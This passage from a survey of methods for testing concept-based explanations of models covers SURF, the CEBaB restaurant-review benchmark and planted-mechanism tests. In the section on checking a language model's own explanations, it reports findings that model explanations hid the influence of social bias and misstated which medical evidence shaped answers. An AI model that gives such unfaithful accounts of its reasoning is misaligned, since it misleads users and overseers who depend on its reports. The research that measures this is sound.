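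SURF works only at the final layer. *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja, 2025) acknowledges that off-distribution activations are less of a problem for deletion tests there, because the rest of the network is linear. But it also finds that deletion scores depend on how the concept is deleted, which remains an objection to those tests. The paper introduces an explainer trained to do well on an earlier version of SURF, and reports that it beats previous methods by at least 30% on that measure. A surrogate test can therefore be as circular as a deletion test, because an explainer can be trained on the same measure that is used to evaluate it.

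### CEBaB

A test is more convincing if its standard comes from outside the explainer's own method. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked people to edit restaurant reviews so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) changed and everything else stayed the same. A worker might turn praise for the food into a complaint, or delete any mention of the food.

The workers expanded 2,299 real reviews into a collection of 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each text for every aspect and gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the one the worker intended.

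Suppose $x$ is a review, $x'$ is the edited version and $f$ is the model. The true effect of the edit on the model is $f(x') - f(x)$, a list of changes in the class scores. An explainer $E$ sees the original and has to predict this effect. Its score, the ICaCE-Error, is the average distance between the predicted and true effects over all $N$ pairs:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,x')} \text{Dist}\big(f(x') - f(x),\; E(x, c')\big)$$

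where $c'$ is the new value of the concept. Abraham and colleagues use three distances. One compares only the directions of the two effects, one compares only their sizes, and one compares both. If an edit raises the probability of "positive" by 0.35 and an explainer predicts a fall of 0.35, the size is exactly right and the direction is exactly wrong.

The edits also show how a model differs from the people whose ratings it learned to predict. The table gives the average change in star rating for human raters and for BERT, a language model trained on the reviews.

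| Aspect | Negative to positive: people | Negative to positive: BERT | Positive to unmentioned: people | Positive to unmentioned: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | −1.02 | −0.82 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | −0.47 | −0.23 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned, but a change from bad to good service affects BERT's ratings noticeably more than people's. A faithful explanation of BERT should report 1.42, even though 0.98 better describes how people rate restaurants.

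They tested six explainers and a simple baseline on BERT. The baseline uses a sampled review in place of the human edit and subtracts the model's output for the original review from its output for the sampled one. It did best at predicting both the direction and the size of the effects. Only two explainers, INLP and S-Learner, matched it on any distance measure. INLP, which removes a concept by repeatedly projecting out directions that reveal it, tied for first on direction. S-Learner is a surrogate trained to predict the model's outputs from the four aspect labels. TCAV and ConceptSHAP never came first.

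Those results include one success for removal and one for output matching, so they don't favour either approach. The comparison is also slightly uneven. The baseline and S-Learner are given the edit to predict and use estimated labels for all four aspects, while INLP, TCAV and ConceptSHAP have neither advantage. INLP can only estimate the effect of removing a concept, not of changing the food from bad to good.

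An explainer that passed CEBaB would predict how a model's output changes when a person rewrites one aspect of a review. Passing wouldn't show how the model works inside, or that the explainer could handle other concepts. Some of the edits in CEBaB were large, which increases the risk of unintended changes.

There are few alternatives to CEBaB. *MCCE* describes CEBaB as the only dataset its designers knew of with edited texts that people had checked. Later explainers, unlike the original six, have also trained on CEBaB's edits. The proxies in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, for example, had up to 19,684 training pairs. All versions of a review stay on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the proxies can't simply memorise the answers, but they are tested on the same kind of edit they learned from.

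### Checking a language model's own explanation

A language model's explanation of its answer may leave out something that influenced the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) tests such explanations by changing concepts in the question. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as a person's gender or a patient's symptom, and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. The researchers then estimate how much each concept affects the first model's answer and compare this with how often that model's explanations cite the concept as a reason.

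The explanations are faithful in this sense if the concepts they cite are the ones with large effects. On questions about social stereotypes, Matton and colleagues found explanations that hid the influence of social bias. On medical questions, they found misleading claims about which evidence had affected the answer.

Passing this test would show that a model's stated reasons match how it responds to edits of the question, but not that it followed the reasoning in its explanation. Automatic rewriting is cheaper than CEBaB's human editing, but a rewritten question may contain unintended changes, and any concept the second model fails to list goes untested.

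### Models with a planted mechanism

Researchers can also build a model whose mechanism they already know. Zhou and Shah did this with the film reviews. They replaced every label with a random one, so the original words no longer predicted the label, then altered the texts to reveal the new label. In one version they inserted a word such as "terrible" or "excellent" at the beginning or end, and in another they inserted a whole sentence. In a third they changed common words and punctuation throughout the text, for example turning every article into "a" for one label and "the" for the other.

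A model trained on the altered texts can predict the labels only by using the planted clues. If a text contains five planted words, precision is the share of the explainer's five top-ranked words that are planted.

| Explainer | Inserted word | Inserted sentence | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gradient | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
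| Direct search | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Occlusion found a single planted word every time. In texts with replaced words, it did worse than everything except random scores, even though its correlation with single removals is perfect by definition. About 27% of the words in these texts revealed the label, so removing one left many others, which probably explains the poor result.

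The direct search does no better than LIME here, but it did better when only the positive texts contained an inserted sentence. Its precision rose to 0.92, compared with 0.84 for LIME and 0.79 for occlusion. Deleting the sentence from a positive text turns it into an ordinary negative one, a change that comprehensiveness scores highly. When each label has its own sentence, deletion leaves a text with no clue to its label, a kind of text the model never saw in training.

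An explainer can't pass this test by optimising against the model's outputs, because they don't contain the answer. But the answer isn't fully certain, because training guarantees that the model uses some of the planted words, not all of them. If the model relies only on the punctuation, an explainer that correctly ignores "a" and "the" gets a lower score. Zhou and Shah also left out texts that contained no clue, since scores for the words that are present can't show that a model responded to a missing one.

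Lakkaraju and Bastani's rule-based bail model avoids this uncertainty because anyone can read its rules. The explanations that left out race and gender would fail a planted-mechanism test despite their high fidelity.

Passing this kind of test shows that an explainer can find a known clue in a model built to use it. That is a good minimum requirement, but it is weaker evidence of how the explainer performs on an ordinary network, where the clues may be subtler and interact in ways the test didn't include.

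### What a removal score gets right

Unlike every other method in these comparisons, a removal score involves no estimation once a researcher has fixed the input, the concept, the replacement value, the layer and the output to measure. Running the model with and without the concept gives its actual response to the removal, apart from rounding. Averaging over random replacement values adds some sampling error, but more runs reduce it.

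Testing a removal score by performing the same removal is circular, but this is less of a problem than it first appears. Passing the test shows only that the code works, but the score describes that removal by definition, so no further evidence of this is needed. The same test is informative about a gradient, a Sobol index or a learned relevance, because any of these could fail it even with correct code.

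CEBaB's standard is close to a removal score. When an edit deletes all mention of the food, the measured effect is the output without the concept minus the output with it, which is the removal score with its sign reversed. A researcher with the human edits could calculate the score directly and get an error of zero. The benchmark tests whether a method that doesn't need human edits, such as projecting out a direction, gives the same answer.

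The dispute is therefore about how to interpret the model's response to a removal. For example, a score of zero for a redundant concept correctly describes the effect of removing that concept alone. It misleads only when someone takes it to mean that the model doesn't use the concept.
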